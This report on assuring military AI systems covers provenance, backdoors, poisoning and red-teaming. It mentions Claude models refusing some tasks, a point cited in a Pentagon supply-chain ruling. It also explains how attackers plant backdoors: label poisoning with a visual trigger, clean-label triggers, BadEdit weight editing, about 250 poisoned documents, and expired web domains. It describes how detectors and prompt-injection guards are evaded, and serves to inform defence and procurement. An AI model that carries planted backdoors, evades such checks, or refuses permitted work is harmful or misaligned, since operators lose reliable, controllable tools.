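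## Provenance: trusting data, models and suppliers

An attacker who corrupts the vehicle detector before delivery doesn't need to break into the ground station, because the force installs the corrupted model itself. Its access rules and integrity checks then protect the flaw as well as the rest of the system. Ministries try to guard against this by asking suppliers for provenance, the documented origin and history of data, models and components.

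### Origin, integrity and soundness

A buyer needs to know where a model came from, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether it was sound to begin with. Evidence that settles one of these questions may be irrelevant to the others.

Suppose a company sells the vehicle detector and says it trained the model on footage from its own aircraft. The buyer can check that claim against flight records, training logs and invoices from the firm that labelled the frames. To show that nobody has changed the model, the company signs the file. Its software computes a fingerprint of the model and combines it with a secret number, the private key, to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the file has changed since the company signed it.

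But one of the labellers may have worked for the enemy and taught the model to ignore any truck with a yellow cross on its roof. The company doesn't know this and signs the finished model. The buyer finds that the signature is valid and installs an exact copy of a model with a backdoor. Signing the labels as they arrived would only have helped investigators trace them to that person later.

Signatures do reveal tampering that happens after signing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Wiz gained access to private models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An intruder with that access might alter a customer's model, and a signature made before the upload would expose the change. Another attacker might download a public model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name.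 That attacker can sign the copy with their own key, so the buyer has to check whose key it is.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

The hostile labeller chooses a trigger that is rare in ordinary footage, such as the yellow cross. In a few hundred frames, the labeller adds a cross to the roof of each truck and deletes the truck's box. Early in training, the model draws boxes around these trucks like any others, and the loss is high because the labels show nothing there. The training program therefore adjusts the weights until a yellow cross cancels out the evidence for a truck. The model still detects trucks without a cross as well as before, so its accuracy on ordinary footage hardly changes.

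Testing on frames kept out of training is unlikely to reveal the problem. If none of those frames contains a cross, nothing triggers the backdoor. If the frames come from the same corrupted collection, a few will contain a cross, but those will also be mislabelled, so the test will count the missed trucks as correct answers.

An attacker does not always need false labels to manipulate a model. In some of their experiments on malware detectors, Reese and colleagues planted the trigger only in harmless files and left the labels alone, so a reviewer who checked every label would find no mistakes. The model learned to treat the trigger as a sign that a file was harmless.

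An attacker with access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor without touching the training data. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called BadEdit, which changes selected weights in a language model using only 15 ordinary examples and their poisoned counterparts. In its inventors' tests on two models, the larger with six billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, the attack's success rate was often near 100%. A complete and accurate record of the training data would not help a buyer find this kind of backdoor, but comparing the model with a fingerprint taken before the edit would.

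### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to express the difficulty of poisoning a model as the share of its training data an attacker must control. If an attacker needed to control 0.1% of the text, for example, larger models would be harder to poison because they normally learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training text.

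Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to train the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. The team counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with perplexity up by more than 200 at the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

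The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. Souly and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters to obey harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate.

These results apply most directly to language models that a ministry buys or adapts, because they learn from enormous amounts of public text. Reese and colleagues describe one practical way to corrupt that text. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address and put new material there. Ministries that fine-tune a model on examples written by contractors should pay attention to the second experiment, since one hostile contractor could easily write a few hundred.

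The figure of 250 should be treated with caution for several reasons. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that quietly altered intelligence summaries might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Leading commercial models are also probably much larger than 13 billion parameters.

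The study did not cover images, so its evidence is only suggestive for the vehicle detector. It still gives a buyer reason to distrust contracts that set a maximum percentage of bad labels. In a collection of a million frames, a limit of 0.1% would allow 1,000 false labels, and a hostile labeller could give all of them the same trigger.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

If a supplier cannot or will not show its training data, the buyer can examine only the finished model. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out how much such an examination could reveal. NIST staff trained clean and backdoored models and gave some to research teams for practice. The teams submitted detection programs, which NIST tested on models it had withheld, using machines cut off from the internet. In some later rounds, the teams had only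 one clean and one backdoored model to practise on.

The two most successful methods in the programme were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis checks the model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected error. Applied to the vehicle detector, it would search for a small pattern that makes the detector miss trucks. A pattern that worked on nearly every truck would suggest a backdoor. Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful of the two, but it needs far more computing power.

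Reese and colleagues report excellent scores for some detectors of backdoored models, but attackers could lower those scores by making their backdoors less reliable. A score of 1.0 means that a detector ranks every backdoored model above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In one round, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0 on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the same detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance. But in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors caused a median drop of less than 0.05.

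An unreliable backdoor may be enough for a military attacker. Hiding even half of a column of 40 trucks from the operator's screen would conceal 20 trucks. Less reliable triggers can also look more natural. For example, a ladder tied to a truck's roof would attract less suspicion than a yellow cross. In a 2024 competition that Reese and colleagues describe, small patches used to trigger backdoors in an image classifier worked 92% to 98% of the time, while ordinary objects such as a fork or a potted plant worked 17.6% to 42.8% of the time.

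Models can also develop similar weaknesses without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans and give the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grass. So if inspectors discover that a certain roof rack hides trucks from the detector, they can't tell from the model alone whether somebody planted the weakness, but the enemy can exploit it either way.

TrojAI's set-up resembles a defence purchase, because the inspectors had to judge a model that somebody else had built. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work, so a ministry should not assume that a detector proven on models for colour photographs will work on a model for infrared images. False alarms would also be a problem. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, and a scanner caught 90% of backdoors while wrongly flagging 10% of clean models, only about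 one in 12 flagged models would have a backdoor.

Good records can make backdoors easier to find. Reese and colleagues found that detection was much simpler when a supplier had fine-tuned a known model, because inspectors could examine the differences between the two. A ministry can make that comparison if it knows which version its supplier started from and keeps a copy, though this won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original. Nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor with certainty and leave the rest of the model intact, so the safest remedy is to retrain on clean data, and the ministry needs records to know which data are clean.

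### What the Pentagon asks suppliers to record

The Department of Defense's 2025 guide advises organisations to counter supply-chain threats by setting standards and identifying trustworthy sources of data, hardware, software and algorithms. It also lists specific controls.

| Control | What it covers | Example for the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| SR-4, provenance | Records of origin and later changes | Who filmed and who labelled each frame |
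| SR-4(3), validation as genuine | Checks that a delivered item is authentic and unaltered | Checking the signature against the supplier's public key |
| SR-6, supplier assessments and reviews | The supplier's own reliability | Who owns the labelling firm and how it vets its staff |
| SR-8, notification agreements | Duties to report a compromise | The labelling firm reports a stolen account |
| SR-9, tamper resistance and detection | Protection against unauthorised changes | An alarm if the model file changes in storage |

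SR-4, SR-6 and SR-9 appear in the table for the first stage, when a team designs or buys a system, but not in the tables for development and use. A team that followed only the tables could therefore investigate its labelling firm just once. The guide's text does call for frequent supplier reviews and for fresh checks whenever suppliers release new functions.

These controls provide more evidence about origin and integrity than about soundness. A labelling firm with honest owners, careful records and secure computers can still employ a hostile labeller. An enhancement to SR-6 calls for testing and analysis, but the Department of Defense marks it as applying to the infrastructure and not to the model, whose tests appear elsewhere in the guide.

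The department also wants a model's security evidence to include a software bill of materials, a list of its software components. If someone discovers a flaw in a library that resizes images, a ministry can search its lists for every detector that uses that library. An ordinary software bill of materials need not mention the training data or the model that the supplier started from, so some developers propose an AI bill of materials that includes both. A ministry that had caught the hostile labeller could use this list to find every model trained on that person's labels, but the list would not have shown that the labeller was hostile.

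Allied agencies give similar advice. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published joint guidance on AI data security with partners including cyber agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, which is voluntary, recommends tracking where data come from and using digital signatures to detect changes.

### Section 1513 and the cost to suppliers

In Section 1513 of the 2026 act, Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI and to amend the procurement rules, or take similar action, so that suppliers have to follow it. The text in AGORA covers source code, weights, training data and the software used to evaluate a model. It lists data poisoning and counterfeit parts as supply-chain risks, and also covers insider threats, tampering and theft.

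The requirements should be proportionate to the risk. The strictest apply to the most capable systems, which must have protection similar to that of national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework will also feed into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Pentagon's programme for checking its contractors' cybersecurity.

The duty covers companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host its AI. A labelling firm that works only for the detector's supplier might have no such agreement. The Pentagon could still apply the rules to that firm by requiring the supplier to pass them on, and it would need to do so because the hostile labeller works there.

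Neither the framework nor a new procurement rule seems to have been published by November 2026. The act required a progress update to Congress by mid-June but set no deadline for the framework. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* warns that changes to procurement rules sometimes take two to four years or more. In the meantime, the Pentagon can negotiate security requirements contract by contract, but different offices may ask for different terms.

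The main objection to the section is cost, particularly for small firms. If an assessment costs $200,000, that is 10% of a $2 million contract but only 0.1% of a $200 million one. A small company with a better detector might not bid, leaving the Pentagon more dependent on a few large suppliers. Freshfields, in *AI supply chain and security*, expects the section to follow the pattern of earlier cybersecurity rules, under which some companies accepted the rules without investing enough to comply and later paid settlements to the Department of Justice, while others prepared early and gained an advantage over competitors. Preparing early is easier for companies that can afford to spend money before the rules exist.

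Congress anticipated part of this objection. The Secretary must weigh costs, including slower AI development, and the rules must, as far as practicable, fit what each supplier does. A firm that only stores a model might face fewer requirements than the firm that trained it. The framework must also identify funding mechanisms, which could include help for small suppliers. But the section doesn't exempt small suppliers, so how much they pay will depend on how the Pentagon writes the rules.

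### Models that a ministry cannot inspect

A ministry that commissions a vehicle detector can insist on seeing the training footage and labels, but one that buys access to a commercial language model usually can't see the training data. Even complete access might not help much, because the vendor may have collected billions of documents, and nobody could read them all to find 250 bad ones.

The vendor can also change the model after the ministry has tested it. An update might improve the model's summaries but make it refuse a task that officers rely on it for, or weaken its resistance to prompt injection. If the vendor goes bankrupt, raises its prices or falls out with the government, the ministry could lose the model entirely. Japan's Defence AI Vision warns about dependence on particular suppliers, and this risk is a good reason to heed that warning.

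A ministry can reduce these risks by running a fixed copy of the model on its own servers, so the vendor can't suddenly change or remove it, and by testing each update before installing it. But a fixed copy keeps its flaws until the ministry accepts an update. It also keeps any backdoor or restriction the vendor trained into it.

Governments can also exclude vendors by origin. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, an unofficial summary, Section 1532 of the 2026 act bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The section names the Chinese developer DeepSeek and allows waivers for purposes such as research and testing. Such a ban is simple to apply when a contractor downloads a model from DeepSeek, but much harder to enforce if an American supplier has fine-tuned a DeepSeek model, renamed it and kept poor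 records.

### The Anthropic designation

In 2026 the Pentagon used its supply-chain powers against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had insisted on contractual limits on how the government could use the models, and had said publicly that it was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government declared the company a supply-chain risk in March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

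The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a model whose maker might stop it from doing work the department considered lawful and necessary. Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its opinions and had no evidence of malice. It also argued that the government had denied it due process and had alternatives to immediate exclusion.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that its designation as a supply chain risk under a military procurement statute was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

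On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions". It did not dispute the California court's conclusions, since the statute it was applying did not require a bad motive.

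The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the statute more narrowly. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also pointed to tasks Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

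Most commercial vendors train their models and can offer updates, so that part of the reasoning could apply to almost any of them. Anthropic stood out because of its open dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions. The majority has a point that an officer goes without a needed answer whether the model refuses because of sabotage or a published policy. But a ministry can plan around a published restriction by negotiating different terms or choosing another model for that task, which it can't do with a hidden backdoor. Neither ruling depended on finding a backdoor in Claude, and the designation provides no evidence that the replacement models are free of one.

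The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though it does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. By mid-November the company had challenged the ruling. Meanwhile, a contractor whose tool for sorting intelligence reports relies on Claude has to find another model and repeat its security tests. The interruption would be shorter if the contractor had already tested the tool with a second vendor's model.

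## Assurance: showing that a system resists attack

A contractor who replaces Claude with another vendor's model can repeat every required security check and still not know how the new model would perform under attack. The checks establish compliance, meaning that the required safeguards are in place. Assurance is evidence and argument that a system meets its requirements, which for a secure system include working properly while a competent attacker tries to make it fail.

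An inspector could confirm in an afternoon that the ground station checks the fingerprint of the vehicle detector's weights, that only three people can change the threshold, and that the logs are complete. The detector could pass all these checks and still miss any truck with an adversarial patch on its roof. Another team might have attacked its detector for months and found it hard to fool, but lost the records. That team would fail the inspection even though it has learned something about its detector's resistance to attack.

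### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose testers show the detector 300 trucks, picked at random from the conditions in which the force expects to use it, and it finds every one. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of 300 hits in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.99%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than about 1% of trucks. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials without a miss would lower it to 0.1%. The trials have to be independent, so 300 frames of one truck on one morning count as little more than a single trial.

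Suppose the enemy can paint any of 100,000 patterns on a truck's roof, and 100 of them hide the truck from the detector. Testers who try 300 patterns at random have a 74% chance of missing all 100 bad ones. If they do, they will correctly report a failure rate below 1%, since the true rate across all the patterns is 0.1%. But an enemy with a copy of the detector's model can try all 100,000 patterns on a computer, find one that works and paint it on every truck, and the detector will then miss nearly all the trucks.

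Testing against an opponent is therefore a search for failures, usually by a red team, a group that plays the enemy. A successful attack shows that the detector has a weakness, but if every attack fails, that shows only that this team found none with the time, skill and access it had. A useful test report would describe all three. "No success in 500 hours, with full access to the weights" is much better evidence than "no success in 300 attempts".

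### Training a model on attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model while they train it. For each batch of images, the training program first holds the weights still and alters the images, in several small steps, to raise the loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In symbols, the engineers look for weights w that

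minimise the average of [ max L(f_w(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε ],

so that the model learns from the worst version of each picture that the attack can find. If the attack takes ten steps, each round of training needs about eleven times as much computing as usual.

Training a system against attacks mostly protects it from the kinds of change used in that training. A detector trained to ignore tiny changes to every pixel may still miss a truck with a bright patch, and one trained on square patches may be fooled by stripes. Engineers can train against a wider range of attacks, but the enemy can still choose its attack after they have finished.

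Developers use the same idea against prompt injection. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard model that screens what a web-browsing agent reads. An attacking program rewrites hidden instructions until ten have got past the guard for each website or platform. The developers then retrain the guard on the instructions that succeeded, and repeat the process. This is better than training on a fixed list, because real attackers also watch what gets blocked and rewrite their text. But the guard learns from only one attacking program, and a human attacker may think of instructions that program never produces.

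### Detecting odd inputs

Another defence looks for unusual inputs without changing the model. Japan's Ministry of Defense suggests several free tools for this in the appendix to its 2025 guideline. One of them, EQUI(NE2), scores each prediction on the model's confidence and on how far the input lies from the data the model normally handles. Another, PyOD, provides various general methods for finding anomalies in data.

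An operator has limited time to check alarms. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 1,800 a minute, so a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary frames would raise 18 false alarms a minute. Engineers could raise the tool's threshold until only one ordinary frame in 10,000 set it off, or about one every five and a half minutes, but more of the enemy's patches would go undetected. An enemy who knows about the tool can also search for a patch that hides the truck and looks ordinary to it.

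The same trade-off appears in defences for language models. *CausalArmor* (2026) reports tests in which an attacker could read the conversation between a user and an AI agent, and alter the database the agent relied on. With no defence, nearly 90% of attacks succeeded against an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. An existing filter called PiGuard cut that to about 6%, but the agent then completed only 55% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. With the paper's proposed defence, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 71% of its ordinary tasks.

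The developers produced these figures for their own defence. The attacker was adaptive in that it tailored each attack to the conversation, but an attacker who had studied the defence and was trying to get around it would be a stronger test.

Defences have a discouraging record against that second kind of attacker. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) tested a defence for image classifiers that had appeared at a leading security conference. An attack designed for that defence reduced the accuracy of its creators' own released models to zero. The defence was chosen partly because it looked "obviously insecure", so the hundreds of others published each year may not fail as badly. Still, a ministry cannot treat a supplier's published defence as proven just because it passed peer review.

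For similar reasons, NIST argues that security evaluations have to change as attackers do, and recommends competitions in which people try to break real models and defences. A supplier that runs the same test suite every year may score better only because it has learned the suite.

### A guarantee with a radius

Certified robustness is an attempt to prove that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the model's answer, including changes nobody has thought of. The best-known method is randomised smoothing. Software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every value in each copy, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ.

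Let p_A be the probability that the model labels a noisy copy "truck", and p_B the probability of the runner-up, say "empty road". The most common answer stays the same for any change shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every value in the image.

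The formula works because the noise partly masks the attacker's change. An attacker who shifts the image by a length d moves the noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by d/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by the same amount. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the two values start at +1.28 and −1.28 and meet at zero when d/σ reaches 1.28. If σ is 0.25, d is then about 0.32.

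Engineers have to estimate the probabilities by sampling. The 300-trial calculation is valid here even against an attacker, because the engineers' own software draws the noise. If all 300 noisy copies are classified as "truck", p_A is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, and the radius grows to about 0.58.

This is a real proof, but it covers only tiny changes. A colour image has three values per pixel, each between 0 and 1, so a patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 7,500 values. If the patch changes each value by 0.5, the length of the total change is √(7,500 × 0.5²), or about 43.

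| Change to the image | Length | Within a radius of 0.32? |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value changed by 0.3 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Every value in a 50 by 50 colour patch changed by 0.003 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Every pixel of a 10,000-pixel grey image changed by 0.02 | 2.0 | No |
| Every value in a 50 by 50 colour patch changed by 0.5 | 43 | No |

The third row is the barely visible change that defeated the simple linear detector earlier, and even that is six times too long. Covering the patch in the last row with the same probabilities would require a σ of about 34, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no model could find a truck through that much noise.

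Other certificates cover patches specifically. In one design, the model classifies many narrow strips of the image separately, and each result counts as one vote. If a patch can touch at most 20 of 100 strips, it can change at most 20 votes and reduce a lead by at most 40, so a larger lead is safe whatever the patch looks like. The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the engineers assumed, and classifying one strip at a time makes the model worse at recognising trucks. A supplier's claim of "certified robustness" may well be true, but the buyer should ask which changes the certificate covers and how large they can be.

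### What DARPA's GARD programme produced

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD* states, much as academic researchers do, that defences tend to work only against particular attacks and that the usual measures of robustness may have little to do with security. The programme aimed to find defences that worked against broad categories of attack, with a theory to explain why.

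GARD's most visible products are tools for testing. Armory is a virtual testbed for running defences through repeatable scenarios. The programme also worked to mature the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began outside GARD and is the attack library that Japan's guideline suggests. The APRICOT image collection lets researchers compare how well physical patches work against object detectors. Google contributed "test dummies", sample defences that each represent a common approach, for researchers to study.

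DARPA (2021) described Armory as a way to test defences against known attacks and then vary the scenario. This is valuable because it stops developers from choosing a test that favours their own defence. But passing should count only as a minimum standard, since it shows that a defence resisted only the attacks already included in Armory.

By March 2024 the GARD programme was winding down. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical patches, and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had received some of the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing in 2025. In its budget papers, it called existing techniques "brittle" and blamed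 weak testing and a focus on single methods of attack. "State-of-the-art" is a modest claim in this field, because it means only that the defenses are better than the alternatives. GARD's lasting contribution is probably that a project office can now measure how weak its model is without writing its own attacks.

### SABER and tests in the field

GARD dealt mostly with models, while its successor in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), deals with whole vehicles and drones. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have typically tried their attacks in simulations or controlled physical settings, and nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational ones, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". A patch that works in a laboratory may fail in dust and bad light, as the printed decals in Shrestha and colleagues'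 small trial seemed to, or an enemy may combine it with jamming and do far more damage than the laboratory result suggests.

Lieutenant Colonel Bastian (2025) told possible contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation of the programme, that "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist". The Pentagon had no guidelines for accrediting AI red teams, no test ground where they could combine physical and digital attacks, no adequate tools and no agreed tactics. Ordinary cybersecurity testing at the Pentagon has six phases, ending with an adversarial assessment, but Bastian's chart for AI security had only tentative versions of the first three.

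SABER's red team is to combine physical tricks, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare. Against the vehicle detector, the team could jam one sensor so that the software relies on another, which a patch has already compromised. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that past work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

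The first exercise targets a self-driving off-road ground vehicle, and the second a small autonomous drone. Each lasts nine months and includes four experiments. The red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems so the organisers can see how much access matters, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The team must also consider several sensors at once, since the ground vehicle has both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

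The programme's main score measures the red team's performance. It is 1 divided by a weighted average of the share of its normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack (P) and the time (T) and cost (C) of preparing the attack, both scaled. If the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and manages 10 under attack, P is 0.5. With T at 0.4, C at 0.3 and equal weights, the average is 0.4 and the score is 2.5. If the team later halves its time and cost but does no more damage, the average falls to 0.283 and the score rises by 41%. That would beat the programme's most ambitious goal, a 40% improvement, even though the attack would slow the vehicle no more than before.

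Rewarding cheap, quick attacks makes sense, because an enemy can repeat them. But a commander deciding whether to send the vehicle out needs P on its own. The slides also muddle the drone's P, defining it as the failure rate under attack divided by the normal success rate, so a more damaging attack would lower the red team's score. Presumably the organisers have corrected this.

The evidence from SABER will take time, and no results seem to be public yet. In February 2026 DARPA announced a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems, a defence company, to develop attack techniques and tools for the programme (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). The plan runs for 24 months, so if the work started with that contract it would end in early 2028. The systems SABER is meant to assess could enter service within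 one to three years, so some may be in use before the results are available.

### Red-teaming language models

The Pentagon has more experience attacking chatbots. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran a Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program, which held an exercise with cash rewards in spring 2024, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. A later pilot looked at two medical uses, summarising doctors' notes and answering patients' questions. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three language models. The participants found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to officials quoted in Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*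 (2025).

The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations were tested, because 800 problems would be a very high rate in 8,000 conversations but a low one in eight million. The total also combines exploitable weaknesses with biases, which can appear without an attacker. Clinicians are the right people to notice bad medical advice, but they are less likely to try hiding an instruction in a patient's uploaded letter. A ministry would therefore need a second team, made up of professional penetration testers, before it drew conclusions about security.

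### What American rules accept as evidence

American testers distinguish developmental testing, which engineers do as they build a system, from operational testing, which checks whether ordinary troops can use it in realistic conditions. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), the operational test office requires cybersecurity tests to include representative users and surroundings, even the help desk and training material. For the vehicle detector, this would mean testing it at a working ground station with a tired operator, instead of on a laptop.

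The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and binds the department's own staff. Three months later, Bastian told contractors that the department had no operational AI red teams. The department had therefore ordered operational tests of AI before it had people who could carry out the adversarial part.

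Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that a separate manual governs cyber testing during development and applies to all the department's systems. Separating cyber testing from performance testing is sensible, but each team could leave a painted truck for the other to test, so a test plan should name the team that has to try the patches.

The more detailed advice is in non-binding guidebooks. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI in general. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists methods including adversarial testing, continuous testing and runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted program monitors the AI and intervenes if it behaves dangerously. It also mentions certifying a system for particular tasks,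 which suits AI better than a general certificate would. For example, testers could certify the detector for counting trucks in a friendly depot, where nobody is trying to hide them, but not in hostile territory.

In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Department of Defense's test office acknowledges that the tools for assessing AI are "still emerging". Testers' limited access to systems is part of the difficulty. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many research methods don't suit defence purchases, because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. Testers need the model's weights to run the strongest attacks. If the supplier won't share them, government testers can only submit images and observe the outputs, so they may give a good report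 to a detector that an enemy with stolen weights could easily defeat.

Technical measures of performance may also not correspond directly to performance in operations, as CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns. A patch that halves the detector's accuracy on single frames may matter little if the drone circles for ten minutes and needs only one clear view.

### What Britain and Japan ask for

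The UK Ministry of Defence is the most explicit about opponents. Under JSP 936, assurance "must" cover how an AI system behaves outside its operational design domain, the range of conditions it was designed for, wherever it is reasonably likely to leave that domain. The ministry notes that in many defence uses, hostile action may cause this. Teams must show that the system behaves safely on inputs from outside the domain, and must also test realistic edge cases within it. After an update, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones, in case the model has become worse at something it used to do well.

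A separate verification team has to check the model on its own data, collected separately from the training data where possible. This makes it harder for developers to fool themselves, but it would expose the hostile labeller's backdoor only if the new footage happened to include the trigger.

The directive is weaker on how much testing is enough. Teams "should" provide evidence that the tests were sufficient, and the confidence they need depends on the risk. The ministry doesn't say how capable an attacker the tests should assume, or how long a red team should try. The directive also asks teams to consider whether a system should shut down safely or keep working when it fails. For the roof patch, that choice arises only if the system detects that something is wrong.

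The ministry suggests that where AI replaces a person, a team may argue that the AI carries no more risk than the person did. This argument could mislead if it ignores attacks. Suppose a human analyst misses 10% of trucks and the detector misses 5%. In a column of 40 ordinary trucks, the analyst would miss about four and the detector about two. But if the enemy finds a patch that always hides trucks from the detector, the detector would miss all 40, while the analyst would still miss about four. A fair comparison would therefore use miss rates under attack as well as ordinary ones.

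Japan's guideline lists nine aspects of performance to measure, taken from the Pentagon's AI office, including correctness, uncertainty, processing speed, drift and robustness. The ministry explains robustness as resistance to "adversarial attacks and noise, etc." A single score combining the two would be close to useless, because random noise barely affects a model that a deliberate attack can defeat. A project that reports a robustness score should say which kind of disturbance it measured. The ministry also recommends lending prototypes to military units, evaluating them in use and improving them in repeated cycles. That would produce realistic evidence of how the prototypes perform in different weather and with tired operators, and against opponents too if another unit had orders to hide from them.

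### What auditors have found

There seems to be no public audit, American or British, of how many military AI projects have had their models attacked in tests before use, who carried out the attacks, or what access they had. The closest evidence is the Government Accountability Office's finding that some project officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems, but a project can monitor a system for years without testing it against attack.

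The people responsible for the work have been more candid than the auditors. In another DARPA account of SABER, Bastian says that no well-developed capability exists to assess the AI-enabled battlefield systems already deployed. He runs a programme meant to fill that gap, so he has a reason to emphasise it, and classified tests may have gone further than the public record shows. But the Pentagon's operational test office and the National Security Agency are both partners in SABER, and they would have less reason to join if they already had such a capability.

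An auditor could ask whether a red team attacked the model, whether that team had access to the model's weights, what share of its attacks succeeded, and whether anyone changed the design as a result. A project team that had only completed a checklist of controls would struggle to answer. The official who authorises the system could ask the same questions before signing.

### Whether to field a model that nobody can certify

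No test or proof covers every patch, so a critic can argue that no ministry should field the vehicle detector. The usual reply is that armed forces have always accepted weapons with some remaining risk. For example, commanders fire a few more shells if 2% of that type fail to explode.

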